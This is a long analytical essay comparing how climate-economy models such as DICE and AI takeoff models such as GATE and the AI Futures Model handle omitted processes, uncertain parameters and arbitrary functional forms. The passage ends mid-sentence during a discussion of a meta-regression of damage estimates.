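# How climate-economy models handle what they leave out, and what AI takeoff models can take from them

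## What climate-economy models and AI takeoff models compute, and what each leaves out

An integrated assessment model (IAM) links parts from several fields so that each feeds back on the others. In climate research, the parts are the economy and the climate. Economic activity releases greenhouse gases, the gases warm the planet, and the warming harms the economy. Economists have built such models for more than thirty years, and governments use them to help decide how much a tonne of emissions should cost. Newer models describe AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to far exceeding human ability, or in which it sharply speeds up economic growth. Critics have long complained about how much the climate models leave out, and takeoff models also leave out a great deal, as their builders readily admit. Whether the climate modellers' ways of handling omissions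 would work for takeoff models depends on what each kind of model computes.

### Two kinds of climate model

Cost-benefit models put a money value on the harm from warming and weigh it against the cost of cutting emissions. The best known are FUND, PAGE and DICE, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus began developing around 1990. Economists use these models mainly to estimate the social cost of carbon, the money value of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger (2024), in *Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling*, define it as the sum of all future damage from a small extra emission, discounted to the present at the market interest rate. Calculating it requires an equation that converts warming into damage.

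Detailed process models don't need an estimate of climate damage, because somebody has already chosen the goal. A typical question, according to the climate news site Carbon Brief, is how the world could avoid 1.5°C of warming at the lowest cost. The modellers often translate the temperature goal into a carbon budget, a cap on total emissions, as their consortium, the IAMC, explains. They then look for a path that stays under the cap, given limits on technology, labour and finance. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, assesses the results in its reports, and they were central to its special report on 1.5°C, according to Climate Analytics' *Integrated Assessment Models*. A government can use a process model to learn what meeting a target would take, but not whether the target is worth the cost.

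The comparison with AI runs mainly through the cost-benefit kind, and DICE is the easiest of these to take apart.

### Once around DICE

*Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) sets out the equations of DICE-2023. The model represents the world as a single economy with a single good and moves forward in five-year steps.

Capital and labour produce output, which a productivity term scales up. Barrage and Nordhaus fix the future paths of population and productivity, with world population levelling off near 10.8 billion. Each thousand dollars of output initially releases about 0.29 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and this ratio at first falls by 1.5% a year. Land use and other gases such as methane add to total emissions. The control rate represents policy as the share of these emissions that society avoids. Barrage and Nordhaus put it at about 5% under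 the policies of 2023.

The carbon dioxide then builds up in the air. The land and oceans absorb some of it, but the share that stays in the air grows with cumulative emissions. Each doubling of the concentration adds the same amount of heat, enough to eventually cause 3°C of warming, though this takes a long time because the ocean warms slowly.

Next comes the damage function, the equation that turns a rise in temperature into a loss of economic output:

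$$\Omega = 0.003467\,T^2$$

Here $T$ is the rise in global mean temperature since pre-industrial times, in degrees Celsius, and $\Omega$ is the share of world output that the warming destroys. At 3°C the loss comes to 3.12% of output, and at 6°C to 12.5%. Because of the square, each further tenth of a degree costs more than the last: the step from 2.0 to 2.1°C takes another 0.14% of output, and the step from 3.0 to 3.1°C takes 0.21%. (Whether any evidence supports a square, as opposed to some steeper curve, is an old quarrel.) The loss then goes back into output:

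$$Q = (1-\Lambda)(1-\Omega)\,A\,K^{0.3}L^{0.7}$$

$K$ is capital, $L$ labour and $A$ productivity, while $\Lambda$ is the share of output that society spends on cutting emissions. People consume or invest the remaining output, $Q$. Warming therefore leaves less to invest, which means less capital and slightly lower output and emissions in the next step. This feedback weakly slows further warming.

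So far nobody in the model has decided anything. The decisions belong to an imaginary planner who picks savings and the control rate for every period at once, so as to make this sum as large as possible:

$$W=\sum_t \frac{L_t\,c_t^{\,1-1.5}}{1-1.5}\,(1.01)^{-t}$$

$c_t$ is consumption per head in year $t$. The exponent of 1.5 makes an extra dollar worth less to rich people than to poor ones. If our descendants consume twice as much as we do, a dollar for them counts about a third as much as a dollar for us. The last factor shrinks the welfare of later generations by 1% a year simply because they live later. The planner weighs the damage against the cost of cutting emissions, which rises steeply with the control rate. Removing all emissions would cost about 11% of output in 2020 and 2.7% in 2100, while removing half would cost about a sixth as much. The best policy raises the control rate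 until avoiding the last tonne costs as much as the harm that tonne would do. The price at that point is the social cost of carbon, and Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues show that it is also the best carbon tax, unless the planner has already cut emissions to zero.

### The takeoff models

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI takeoff would go. Most recent ones build in some way on Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). Davidson starts from effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, so better software counts like extra chips. His best guess is that training an AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that could do only 20% of them, weighted by economic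 value. He then simulates how fast spending, better chips and better software would close this gap, with AI doing more and more of the research along the way. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, wrote the code and ran the simulations, as it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

In March 2025 Epoch AI published its own model and called it an integrated assessment model. *GATE* (2025) describes three modules connected in a loop.

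The first module turns money into effective compute. Money can buy chips, or it can pay for research that makes chips or software more efficient. For software the equation is

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta\, S^{-\phi}\, I^{\lambda}$$

where $S$ is the efficiency of software, $I$ is spending on software research, and $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\lambda$ are constants. When $\phi$ is positive, every past gain makes the next one harder to find. Hardware has an equation of the same form, with the difference that better software improves every chip already in use and better chip designs help only with new purchases. Some frictions are present: the faster the economy tries to add chips, the more each one costs, and chips lose about 30% of their value a year. The builders also put a ceiling on usable compute, because the Earth can shed only so much heat.

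The second module turns effective compute into automated tasks. AI automates no additional tasks until compute passes a threshold. The share of tasks it can do then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute until it reaches 100%. If the gap between the threshold and full automation were a factor of 10,000, as in Davidson's best guess, each tenfold increase in compute above the threshold would automate another quarter of the tasks that humans still did at the start. The compute available to run the trained AI then determines how many "digital workers" each automated task gets.

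The third module turns tasks into output. It resembles the DICE production function, but with labour split into many tasks that are divided between people and AI. The tasks are complements, which means that plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half and that AI supplies unlimited labour for half of all tasks. If the people who used to do those tasks can do nothing else, the economy's total effective labour only doubles, because the other half of the tasks limit it. If they all move to the remaining tasks, it quadruples, and it stays finite until AI can do every task.

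In GATE, part of the output goes back into chips and research. GATE also has a planner, who maximises discounted consumption in nearly the same form as in DICE. Both models extend the same textbook theory of growth, in which a society gives up consumption now for more later. DICE adds emission cuts to the investment options, and GATE adds compute and AI research. In DICE, more output causes more damage, which reduces output, whereas in GATE more output leads to more AI, which raises output further. GATE has no term corresponding to $\Omega$, so AI does no harm in the model. Because GATE's feedback is self-reinforcing, small errors in it compound.

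The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario *AI 2027*, covers software research at a single leading AI company but not the world economy. It divides events into three stages.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The model extends a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The trend tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long people need for them. The model adjusts this trend down where chips, money or staff may grow more slowly, and up where AI already speeds up the research. The stage ends with an Automated Coder that could replace the company's entire coding staff. The second stage concerns research taste, the skill of choosing good directions, picking the right experiments and learning from them. It ends when an AI has as much taste as the best human researcher and can do the whole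 job. In the third stage, the AI improves itself until it nears the limits of intelligence.

The third stage depends on whether the AI's taste, its skill at finding ideas, improves quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. If it does, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the one before, even without extra chips. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, taste improves slightly too slowly: if nothing else contributed, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. But the doublings do speed up in 38% of the simulations, so the median result is a poor guide to what one should be prepared for.

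GATE and the AI Futures Model each include a large component that the other leaves out. Thomas Kwa points out in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that the AI Futures Model has no feedback from the wider economy like GATE's. GATE does not model research taste.

### Processes without an equation

An unmodeled process affects the real outcome but has no equation or parameter in the model. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that the studies behind their damage estimate generally omit biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest. Damage in their model, DICE, depends only on the current temperature, not on how long the warming has lasted, which affects sea level rise, or how quickly it happened, which affects how well people can adapt. DICE also cannot represent large-scale migration because it has only one region.

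DICE includes an estimate of the damage from tipping points, thresholds past which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly, but it doesn't model the thresholds themselves. Barrage and Nordhaus took a separate study's estimate that tipping points would reduce output by another 1% at 3°C and added it to the damage estimate from which they calculate the coefficient in the damage function. Because damage in that function scales with the square of temperature, the added 1% becomes 0.25% at 1.5°C and 4% at 6°C, rising smoothly with no threshold.

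GATE's builders list several things the model leaves out. It has no data constraint, so an AI company with enough compute never runs short of good training material. It also leaves out market structure, because the planner coordinates all investment, while real AI companies race each other and may hold a capable model back or rush it out. Because it uses a planner, the current version also yields no prices, wages or interest rates, the outputs that an outsider could most easily check against real markets. Regulation is missing too, such as rules that keep the work of judges and lawyers in human hands. Finally, productivity grows only as AI takes over tasks, so AI never speeds up medicine or materials science in a way that makes the whole economy more productive.

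The builders left out that last process because it would make the planner's problem very hard to solve. With it, many settings would produce growth so explosive that future consumption has no upper limit. They say the process is among the mechanisms that interest economists most, and that leaving it out may make their estimates too conservative. Some of the gaps in DICE have a similar origin. Barrage and Nordhaus keep the climate part small because full climate models are far too complex to put inside an optimisation.

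The omissions do not all push the results in the same direction. The last column of the table gives the likely error, in most cases as the models' builders describe it.

| What the model omits | Model | Likely error in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events, social unrest | DICE | Damage too low |
| Scarce or costly training data | GATE | Automation too early |
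| Productivity growth outside AI | GATE | Economic growth too slow |
| Rules against automating certain occupations | GATE | Economic growth too fast |
| Rivalry between AI companies | GATE | Direction unclear |
| Delays between building an AI and using it | Davidson's model | Takeoff too slow in reality, too fast in the model |
| Sudden jumps in capability | Davidson's model | Takeoff too slow |
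| Scarce training data | AI Futures Model | Automated Coder too early |
| Automation of chip-making and of the wider economy | AI Futures Model | Takeoff too slow |

Nearly all the processes missing from climate-economy models are harms, so when Barrage and Nordhaus made an allowance for them, they only had to decide how much damage to add. Takeoff models leave out both frictions, which slow AI progress or its economic effects, and accelerants, which speed them up, and it is disputed which weigh more. Leaving out many obstacles therefore doesn't necessarily make a takeoff model too fast.

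### Uncertain numbers and missing equations

Parameter uncertainty arises when a model has a term for some process but the modeller does not know its value. For example, Davidson's best guess for the gap in his model is a factor of 10,000, but he finds anything from ten to a hundred million plausible. The omission of data from GATE is a different problem, because the model has no term for data and so no value to be unsure about.

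Modellers usually handle uncertain parameters with Monte Carlo simulation. They assign each parameter a probability distribution, draw a value from each at random, run the model, and repeat this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the output is, given the uncertainty in the inputs. Davidson's simulation gave a median of 2.9 years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with 10% of runs under 0.8 years and 10% over 12.5 years.

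Varying a model's parameters does not show the effect of an equation the model lacks. If the model is $f$ and its parameters are $\theta$, each run computes $f(\theta)$. The real outcome is $g(\theta, z)$, where $z$ is something missing from the model, such as the supply of training data. Every draw changes $\theta$ but uses the same $f$, so a million draws provide no more information about $z$ than one does. As research estimates the parameters more precisely, the spread of results may shrink while the gap between $f$ and $g$ stays the same.

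Earlier versions of DICE, for example, had a linear carbon cycle, so the share of an emission still in the air after a century was the same however large the emission. In a comparison of detailed carbon-cycle models, about 30% of a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon remained after a hundred years, compared with 70% of a pulse of 5,000 billion tonnes. Changing the coefficients of the linear equations could not reproduce this difference. Doing so required new equations, which DICE received in 2023. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues cite work by Simon Dietz and others, who found that economic models without such carbon feedbacks recommend carbon prices that are too low.

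The same thing happens in takeoff models, where the effect can be measured in years. Davidson's choice of equations changed his estimate more than his uncertainty about the numbers in them did. He first estimated his median scenario with simple arithmetic, without AI automation, and got 8 years. Modeling human investment more carefully, with more bottlenecks, raised that to 12. Adding equations for AI's own contribution to research and growth lowered it to 5. A Monte Carlo analysis that varied every parameter then moved the median from 5 to 3.

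In a second case, the AI Futures Project replaced its 2025 model within a year and compared the two. For the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a milestone close to the Automated Coder, the old model with median settings gave January 2027 and the new one December 2031. The new model gives only a 9% chance that the milestone arrives before the old model's median date. Of the five-year difference, the group attributes about one year to revised parameter estimates and another to slower projected growth in computing power and staff. Roughly two come from a smaller effect of early AI help on research, partly because the old model wrongly assumed that software progress never gets harder, and partly because of a bug. The last year is due to an omission. The old model counted researchers' labour but ignored the computing power that their experiments need, and more draws from that model could not have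 revealed the missing input.

The two kinds of uncertainty overlap somewhat, since a modeller who can see two rival structures can write both into the model and let a parameter choose between them. The AI Futures Model has one such parameter, which sets whether successive doublings of task length get easier, and METR reports that it alone can move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Sampling can cover a choice like that, but only among alternatives that somebody has thought of, and each one makes the model bigger. The AI Futures Model already has 33 parameters. Kwa cut his own version down to 8, partly because he finds large models harder to understand and more sensitive to their assumptions. He left out research taste to do so, and his model therefore forecasts when AI research becomes automated but not the takeoff that follows. Barrage and Nordhaus say that a model has to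 stay small for Monte Carlo methods to capture all its major uncertainties, so trying to measure one kind of uncertainty is itself a reason to leave things out.

Epoch AI says in its documentation for GATE that the model's outputs are conditional forecasts of what follows if its assumptions hold, not Epoch AI's predictions of what will happen. Davidson's median of 2.9 years should be read the same way. It assumes that training data never run short and that new AIs are put to work without delay.

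## Functional forms chosen without data

Davidson's answer changed by more years when he changed his equations than when he changed the numbers in them. Climate economists have argued about this kind of sensitivity for more than a decade, mostly over the damage function. The damage function in DICE squares the warming, and critics say nobody has a good reason for that choice.

In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), the MIT economist Robert Pindyck called the damage functions in most models "completely made up". Economic theory doesn't determine how output should fall as the temperature rises. If anything, he thinks, warming should slow growth instead of reducing each year's output separately, because destroyed ecosystems don't recover and money spent on sea walls can't go into factories or research. If warming took a tenth of a percentage point off growth every year, the economy would be about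 8% smaller after 80 years, and the gap would keep widening even if the temperature had stopped rising. He considers the more elaborate models no better founded. Richard Tol, who built FUND, introduces some of its equations with the words "The assumed model is" and in one place calls his own model ad hoc.

Data do not settle the shape of the damage function either. According to Pindyck, modellers usually pick coefficients that reproduce the common wisdom that output falls by 1 to 2% at 2°C of warming and by 2 to 4% at 3 or 4°C. Nordhaus, for instance, cited an IPCC statement that 4°C might cost 1 to 5% of world output, a range the IPCC had taken from a survey of climate-economy models. Pindyck grants that this may do little harm at 2 or 3°C, where most economists expect small losses (perhaps wrongly), but he calls it meaningless to put 5 or 7°C into the same formula. Economists have good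 statistical studies of weather and harvests, or of heat and deaths, but these cover short periods and small fluctuations, and there are no observations of an economy over the 20 or 50 years after 5°C of warming.

Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, adds that Monte Carlo runs can't make up for this, since drawing different coefficients for a quadratic damage function never makes it cubic. If a quadratic and a cubic function both imply a 1.5% loss of output at 2.5°C, then at 6°C the quadratic implies a loss of about 8% and the cubic about 17%. The distributions the modeller draws from are guesses as well. Pindyck took three plausible distributions for future warming, all with the same mean and variance, and got very different estimates of how much people should pay to avoid it.

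### Two curves that agree where anyone has looked

The standard example comes from the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman. Weitzman, in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, wanted to know how far a conventional quadratic damage function might mislead people about extreme warming. The conventional function is

$$D_1(T) = 1-\frac{1}{1+(T/20.46)^2}$$

where $T$ is the warming in degrees Celsius and $D_1$ the share of output lost. Weitzman's alternative has one more term in the denominator:

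$$D_2(T) = 1-\frac{1}{1+(T/20.46)^2+(T/6.081)^{6.754}}$$

The high exponent makes the new term very small when $T$ is well below 6 and very large when $T$ is well above 6. The table gives the loss of output under each formula.

| Warming | Quadratic | With Weitzman's extra term |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.53% | 0.54% |
| 2.5°C | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 5°C | 5.6% | 25% |
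| 6°C | 7.9% | 50% |
| 12°C | 26% | 99% |

At 1.5°C, roughly the warming so far, the curves differ by less than 0.01% of world output, too little for any economic statistic to detect. At 6°C they differ by 42% of world output.

Weitzman's curve is no better supported than the quadratic. He chose round figures for its losses at 6 and 12°C and fitted the coefficients to match. He showed that someone who believes in a catastrophe at 6°C and someone who doesn't can both agree with all the evidence at 2°C.

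The disagreement matters for policy even if 6°C is unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that the world faces a 95% chance of 2.5°C and a 5% chance of 6°C. The quadratic gives an expected loss of 1.8% of output. Weitzman's curve gives 4.1%, more than half of it from the 6°C case. Pindyck makes the same point about the social cost of carbon. Unless the discount rate is very low, the most likely scenarios cause too little damage, in present value, to justify a strict policy, so the case for one depends on the part of the curve that nobody has observed.

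Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021), in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, look to human biology for a reason to expect the damage curve to bend upwards. People cool down by sweating, which stops working when heat and humidity together pass a certain limit. Past that limit, even a healthy person dies within hours. They cite estimates that warming of 3.8°C would put Jakarta permanently past the limit, and that 5.5°C would put New York past it on 55 days a year. A loss of only 6 or 7% of output at 5.5°C is hard to reconcile with these estimates, though air conditioning would save some people and Keen and colleagues don't convert the deadly days into money.

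They also dispute Nordhaus's reason for using a smooth curve. In the manual for an earlier version of DICE, he defended a quadratic without thresholds as consistent with a survey of tipping points led by Timothy Lenton. But Lenton, one of Keen's co-authors, had concluded that several parts of the climate system could pass a threshold within this century and that smooth projections might lull society into a false sense of security.

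Keen and colleagues list the coefficients that Nordhaus used in successive versions of DICE, which imply a loss at 3°C of 2.5% in 2008, 2.3% in 2013, 2.1% in 2017 and 2.0% in 2018. Barrage and Nordhaus raised the figure to 3.1% in 2023. Because the world had not yet warmed by 3°C, these revisions reflect changing judgments about which studies to include and how to weigh them.

Another complaint is that DICE cannot produce an economic collapse, however high one sets the damage. One likely reason is the feature Pindyck objected to, that warming takes a share of each year's output but does not affect productivity growth. If so, even Weitzman's curve would understate a real catastrophe when used in DICE. Nicholas Stern, the economist who led the British government's 2006 review of climate change, complained that the damage functions ignore many kinds of harm, including possibly catastrophic ones.

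### What the defenders answer

Writers for Resources, the magazine of the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, think Pindyck overstates his case. They argue that a formula covering the whole world and every industry has to be simple, and that its simplicity makes it transparent. The formula also summarises detailed studies of farming, energy and other sectors, which rest on ordinary economic reasoning and which Pindyck praises. They concede that the models make only a token allowance for catastrophe, but see no problem as long as users know this and add their own estimate of that risk.

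Pindyck had already denied that the damage functions rest on sector studies, writing that they have little or nothing to do with the detailed research. A later survey of the economic evaluation of climate risks (Rising, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) suggests that each side is right about a different part of the curve. It found that the models do draw on such studies, directly or indirectly, but often on ones from as far back as the 1990s. Modellers then commonly fit the curve to a narrow range of warming, such as 1 to 3°C. The sector studies therefore support the bottom of the curve, and the upper part depends on the formula the modeller used to join the points.

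The DICE formula fits on one line, so anyone can redo Weitzman's comparison on a pocket calculator. This transparency is an advantage because it makes the formula easier to criticize, but the formula is still an assumption.

*Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (Weyant 2017) defends the models differently, attributing the uncertainty more to gaps in scientific and economic knowledge than to flaws in the models. That is probably true, and it clears the modellers of carelessness, but it doesn't make the figure for 6°C any more usable.

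The strongest reply is that officials may do worse without a model. Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, note that American regulators must put a number on the harm from emissions when they write a rule. In 2006 the agency in charge of fuel economy standards called the harm too uncertain to value and left it out, which in effect valued it at zero. A federal appeals court threw out the resulting rule in 2008 because the right value, though uncertain, was "certainly not zero". The agency then proposed $7 a tonne, the average of zero and an estimate of $14. An official estimate from three published models looks better than a figure reached that way. Metcalf and Stock want the government to keep improving its estimates of the social cost of carbon, and they expect large uncertainty to remain for a long time.

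In *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, Metcalf and Stock (2015) compared the models with five alternatives, including expert judgment, and concluded that the models were the best tool available. One of their tests was whether a court would consider the resulting number arbitrary.

Pindyck proposes dropping the damage function and asking experts for a few catastrophic outcomes and their probabilities. In his example, the world fifty years from now has a 20% chance of losing 10% of output, a 10% chance of losing 30% and a 5% chance of losing half, so the expected loss is 7.5%. Dividing the present value of avoiding that loss by the emission cuts needed to avoid it gives a rough social cost of carbon. These probabilities are invented too, as Pindyck more or less admits when he says that the models' equations are only their builders' expert opinion. The advantage of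 his method is that the guesses are about the outcomes that drive the answer, so people can argue about them directly.

He also claims that the choice of model hardly matters, because the discount rate decides nearly everything. Figures that Metcalf and Stock quote from a 2009 report by the National Research Council, which advises the American government, suggest otherwise. With low damages, the harm from a tonne came to $10 at a discount rate of 1.5% and $1 at 4.5%. With higher damages, it came to $100 and $10 at the same rates. Going from the low to the high damage assumption changed the estimate tenfold, as did tripling the discount rate.

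### More data from the same range

Since Pindyck's criticism, economists have tried to replace common wisdom with statistics. A typical study compares a country's economic growth in unusually hot years with its growth in other years. Marshall Burke and two colleagues did this in 2015 and found that growth peaks at an average temperature of about 13°C and falls on either side. To extend this result to 2100, they had to assume that a lasting change in climate has the same effect as a passing change in the weather.

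Much then depends on how long the effect of one hot year lasts. If the economy catches up soon afterwards, the damage is small. If it never catches up, every hot year causes a permanent loss, and the losses accumulate for as long as the planet stays warm. Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, most of them economists at the US Environmental Protection Agency, report in *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2026) that studies increasingly find effects that last for some years and then fade. The projected loss is much smaller if the effects are even slightly less than permanent.

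Kopits and colleagues then ran several of these studies with the same assumptions about population, emissions, warming and growth. Among the studies in which the effect of a hot year persists for a while, the projected loss to the American economy in 2100 ranges from 0.4 to 3.4%, which is narrower and lower than the published figures. Some of the published disagreement therefore came from the inputs rather than the evidence on temperature. The remaining range is still wide, and translates into a harm to the United States of $10 to $65 for each tonne emitted in 2030. Adding deaths from heat, cold and wildfire smoke, which output doesn't measure, raises the range to $46 to $99. Even without those deaths, the harm exceeds the market damage in older models that add up losses sector by sector, which suggests that the older method was missing something.

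The harmonised range also leaves out some of the most alarming results. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig studied swings in the temperature of the whole planet instead of individual countries and found large effects on output. Kopits and colleagues excluded their study because this method makes it harder to rule out that something else drove both temperature and output. That is a reasonable ground, but it means the 3.4% is an upper end only among studies of one type. Richard Newell and two co-authors varied the details of a single type of study. They estimated 800 plausible versions of the relationship between temperature and growth, tested how well each predicted data not used to estimate it, and got a wide range of losses for the end of the century.

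One of the most influential estimates relied partly on bad data. In 2024 Maximilian Kotz and two colleagues at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research reported in *Nature* that past emissions had already committed the world to a loss of 19% of income within 26 years. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, used their damage estimates in its November 2024 climate scenarios, which banks and regulators use to test whether lenders could survive a warmer world. In 2025 other economists traced much of the result to anomalous data for Uzbekistan. When they removed that country, the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. *Nature* retracted the paper that December.

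Outsiders found this error within about a year and a half because the data were public. The larger concern for users of damage functions is how much one country's data affected the result. A few odd years in its record changed a forecast for the end of the century by a factor of nearly three, because the method extrapolates small past differences over many decades of warming.

Correct data would not have solved the underlying problem. Kopits and colleagues point out that studies of this kind can capture only effects that have already occurred to some extent. These studies have greatly improved knowledge of the part of the damage curve where the quadratic and Weitzman's alternative already agree.

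### The same problem in AI task lengths

AI takeoff modellers have a shorter data record than climate-economy modellers, and the trend they extrapolate is steeper. The 2025 timelines model behind *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project has since replaced, started from METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. It extended the trend to the length assumed to mark a superhuman coder, giving roughly equal weight to an exponential curve, in which task length doubles at a constant pace, and a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

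The faster version has a peculiar property. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ months and each later one is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, then $n$ doublings take

$$t_n = T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

As $n$ grows, this sum approaches $T_0/\alpha$ from below. With the builders' central values, a first doubling of 4.5 months and $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is 45 months, by which time the AI has gone through infinitely many doublings. The table shows both versions from the model's starting point of 15 minutes in early 2025. It omits a separate term for AI's help with its own development.

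| Months from the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | No limit |

After a year the two differ by twenty minutes, which is small compared with the uncertainty in such measurements. After three years, one AI can handle a job that takes a week and a half, and the other can handle a job that takes about five years.

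In 2025, a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym published a long critique of the model, and the shape of the curve was one of his main targets. He pointed out that the limit of 45 months doesn't depend on where the curve starts, so the superhuman coder would arrive before the end of the decade even if the initial task length were a nanosecond. The original version also fixed the 10% with no uncertainty around it, although few parameters matter more. One reason the builders had given for the faster shape was that going from tasks of a week to tasks of a year may need fewer new skills than going from an hour to a week. The critic doubted this, partly because AI has far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

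He then tried with METR's record what Weitzman had done with damages, fitting two different faster-than-exponential curves to it. Each had three adjustable numbers, and they fitted about equally well. By 2030, AI's task length is infinite on one curve and a few months on the other. He also drew six curves, each of which someone could defend by arguing that certain data points deserve less weight. Their arrival dates ranged from under a year away to about ten years away, except for one curve that levelled off and gave no date. At the time, the record covered eleven AI systems, and METR had declined to fit anything more complicated than an exponential.

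Two of the model's builders replied. They thanked him, paid him $500 for the mistakes he had found, and withdrew one of their arguments for the faster shape. They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and that ideally the model would include some uncertainty about the function itself, but they kept the curve. They wrote that they would have liked more empirical validation but could not yet get it for every component without leaving out very important factors. They also found the critic's alternative curve less plausible than their own, and argued that the case for shrinking doubling times gets stronger as tasks get longer. That last argument may be right, but it also means that the best evidence for the faster shape lies outside the data available to fit it.

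The builders' broader defence resembles Metcalf and Stock's. They argued that people have to plan for AI somehow and that their model was the least bad available. The critic had already argued, much as Pindyck might have, that a rough model does harm when its polish makes people trust it, and that plans should hold up under extreme uncertainty about how AI develops. The builders think it is important to make a best guess about every factor that affects the forecast. They are partly right, because a simpler model contains guesses too. A plain exponential, for example, relies on the also unproven assumption that doubling times never shrink.

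### How much a good fit is worth

Even an excellent measurement of the loss at 2.5°C of warming would barely distinguish the quadratic from Weitzman's curve. Suppose that an economist gets exactly the quadratic's figure, with a standard error of one percentage point, when the harmonised American studies still range from 0.4 to 3.4%. Someone who had thought the two curves equally likely should now give the quadratic a probability of 51%. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the standard error would have to shrink to a tenth of a percentage point. The two curves' forecasts for 6°C remain as far apart as before, so a belief about the loss at 6°C depends almost entirely on what the person thought before seeing the data.

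A bad fit is much more informative. The physicist ran the *AI 2027* model backwards and found that it implied AI's help with research had made AI progress about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the model's builders had put that speedup at 3 to 30%. Because the mismatch concerns a period that has already happened, it counts against the equation for AI's help whatever one thinks about the future. Checks of this kind can rule out bad curves, but they can't show which of the remaining ones is right.

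The choice of curve has to be based on reasons about the process itself, such as the limits of the human body in the heat, or whether a year-long software project takes skills that a week-long one doesn't. If those reasons don't settle it, a modeller can run the model under each curve that is still plausible and publish all the results. If a takeoff model gives one date under a constant doubling time and another under a shrinking one, the modeller should report both, because an average would hide the date's dependence on that assumption.

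## Allowances made by judgment

Publishing results under several curves does not help with a process that is missing from all of them. The simplest remedy is a judgmental adjustment, in which the modeller estimates roughly how much the missing processes matter and changes an input or the result by that amount, without having to change the equations.

### From a percentage to an amount

In the manual for the 2013 version of DICE, Nordhaus raised economists' monetary estimates of climate damage by 25% to account for impacts that the estimates omitted, including catastrophes. The manual gives no calculation for the 25%. Nordhaus wrote that the figure was consistent with some other studies but acknowledged that it was largely a judgment.

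An allowance set as a percentage of the estimated harm rises and falls with that estimate. If better farm studies halved the estimated losses from bad harvests, the allowance for extinct species would shrink too, even though nobody had learned anything new about species.

In DICE-2023, Barrage and Nordhaus instead state the allowance as an amount. They build the loss at 3°C from three parts, and the table also shows the size of each part at 6°C.

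| Part of the loss | At 3°C | Share of the total | At 6°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed damage studies | 1.62% | 52% | 6.5% |
| Tipping points | 1.00% | 32% | 4.0% |
| Judgmental allowance | 0.50% | 16% | 2.0% |
| Total | 3.12% | 100% | 12.5% |

Just over half of the loss comes from the surveyed studies, and the tipping-point figure comes from a single study led by Simon Dietz. The judgmental allowance is 31% of the surveyed damage, somewhat larger than the old 25%. The harm from one more tonne of emissions rises roughly in proportion to the damage coefficient, so about a sixth of the model's social cost of carbon comes from this allowance.

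Readers can't work out how much the allowance itself has grown since earlier versions, because the published figures don't agree. Barrage and Nordhaus write that the surveyed damage rose from 1.22% in the previous version, and that the new coefficient is almost twice that of the 2016 model. But the coefficients that Keen and colleagues list imply total losses of 2.1% for 2017 and 2.0% for 2018, so the increase is closer to 50%. Adding a 25% allowance to 1.22% gives only 1.5%.

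Barrage and Nordhaus justify the 0.5% by citing impacts that nobody has reliably quantified, uncertainty, and recent research that their survey of studies does not yet reflect. Only the impacts are omissions in the ordinary sense. A modeller can calculate at least part of the effect of uncertainty. If the world is equally likely to warm by 2°C or 4°C, the surveyed part of the loss averages 1.8%, compared with 1.62% for a certain 3°C, because damage rises with the square of the temperature. Anyone who runs a Monte Carlo simulation of DICE-2023 with uncertain warming gets this extra loss automatically, and counts it twice if the 0.5% already includes it. The allowance for recent research should disappear once the next survey includes that research.

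The 2013 allowance of 25% also covered catastrophes. Barrage and Nordhaus increased the remaining allowance even though they now count tipping points separately. The increase may be right, since they describe the allowance as covering other excluded impacts, but nobody can tell without a breakdown of the 2013 figure.

### Measuring what some studies leave out

Peter Howard of New York University and Thomas Sterner of the University of Gothenburg estimate the cost of an omission by comparing studies that have it with studies that don't. Howard and Sterner (2026), in *Methodology Matters*, gathered 105 estimates of global damage from 38 studies and ran a meta-regression, a statistical analysis in which each data point is another study's result. Some of the estimates include catastrophic damage and others leave it out. The difference between them, after allowing for temperature and method, is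 an estimate of what the others miss. Their preferred equation is

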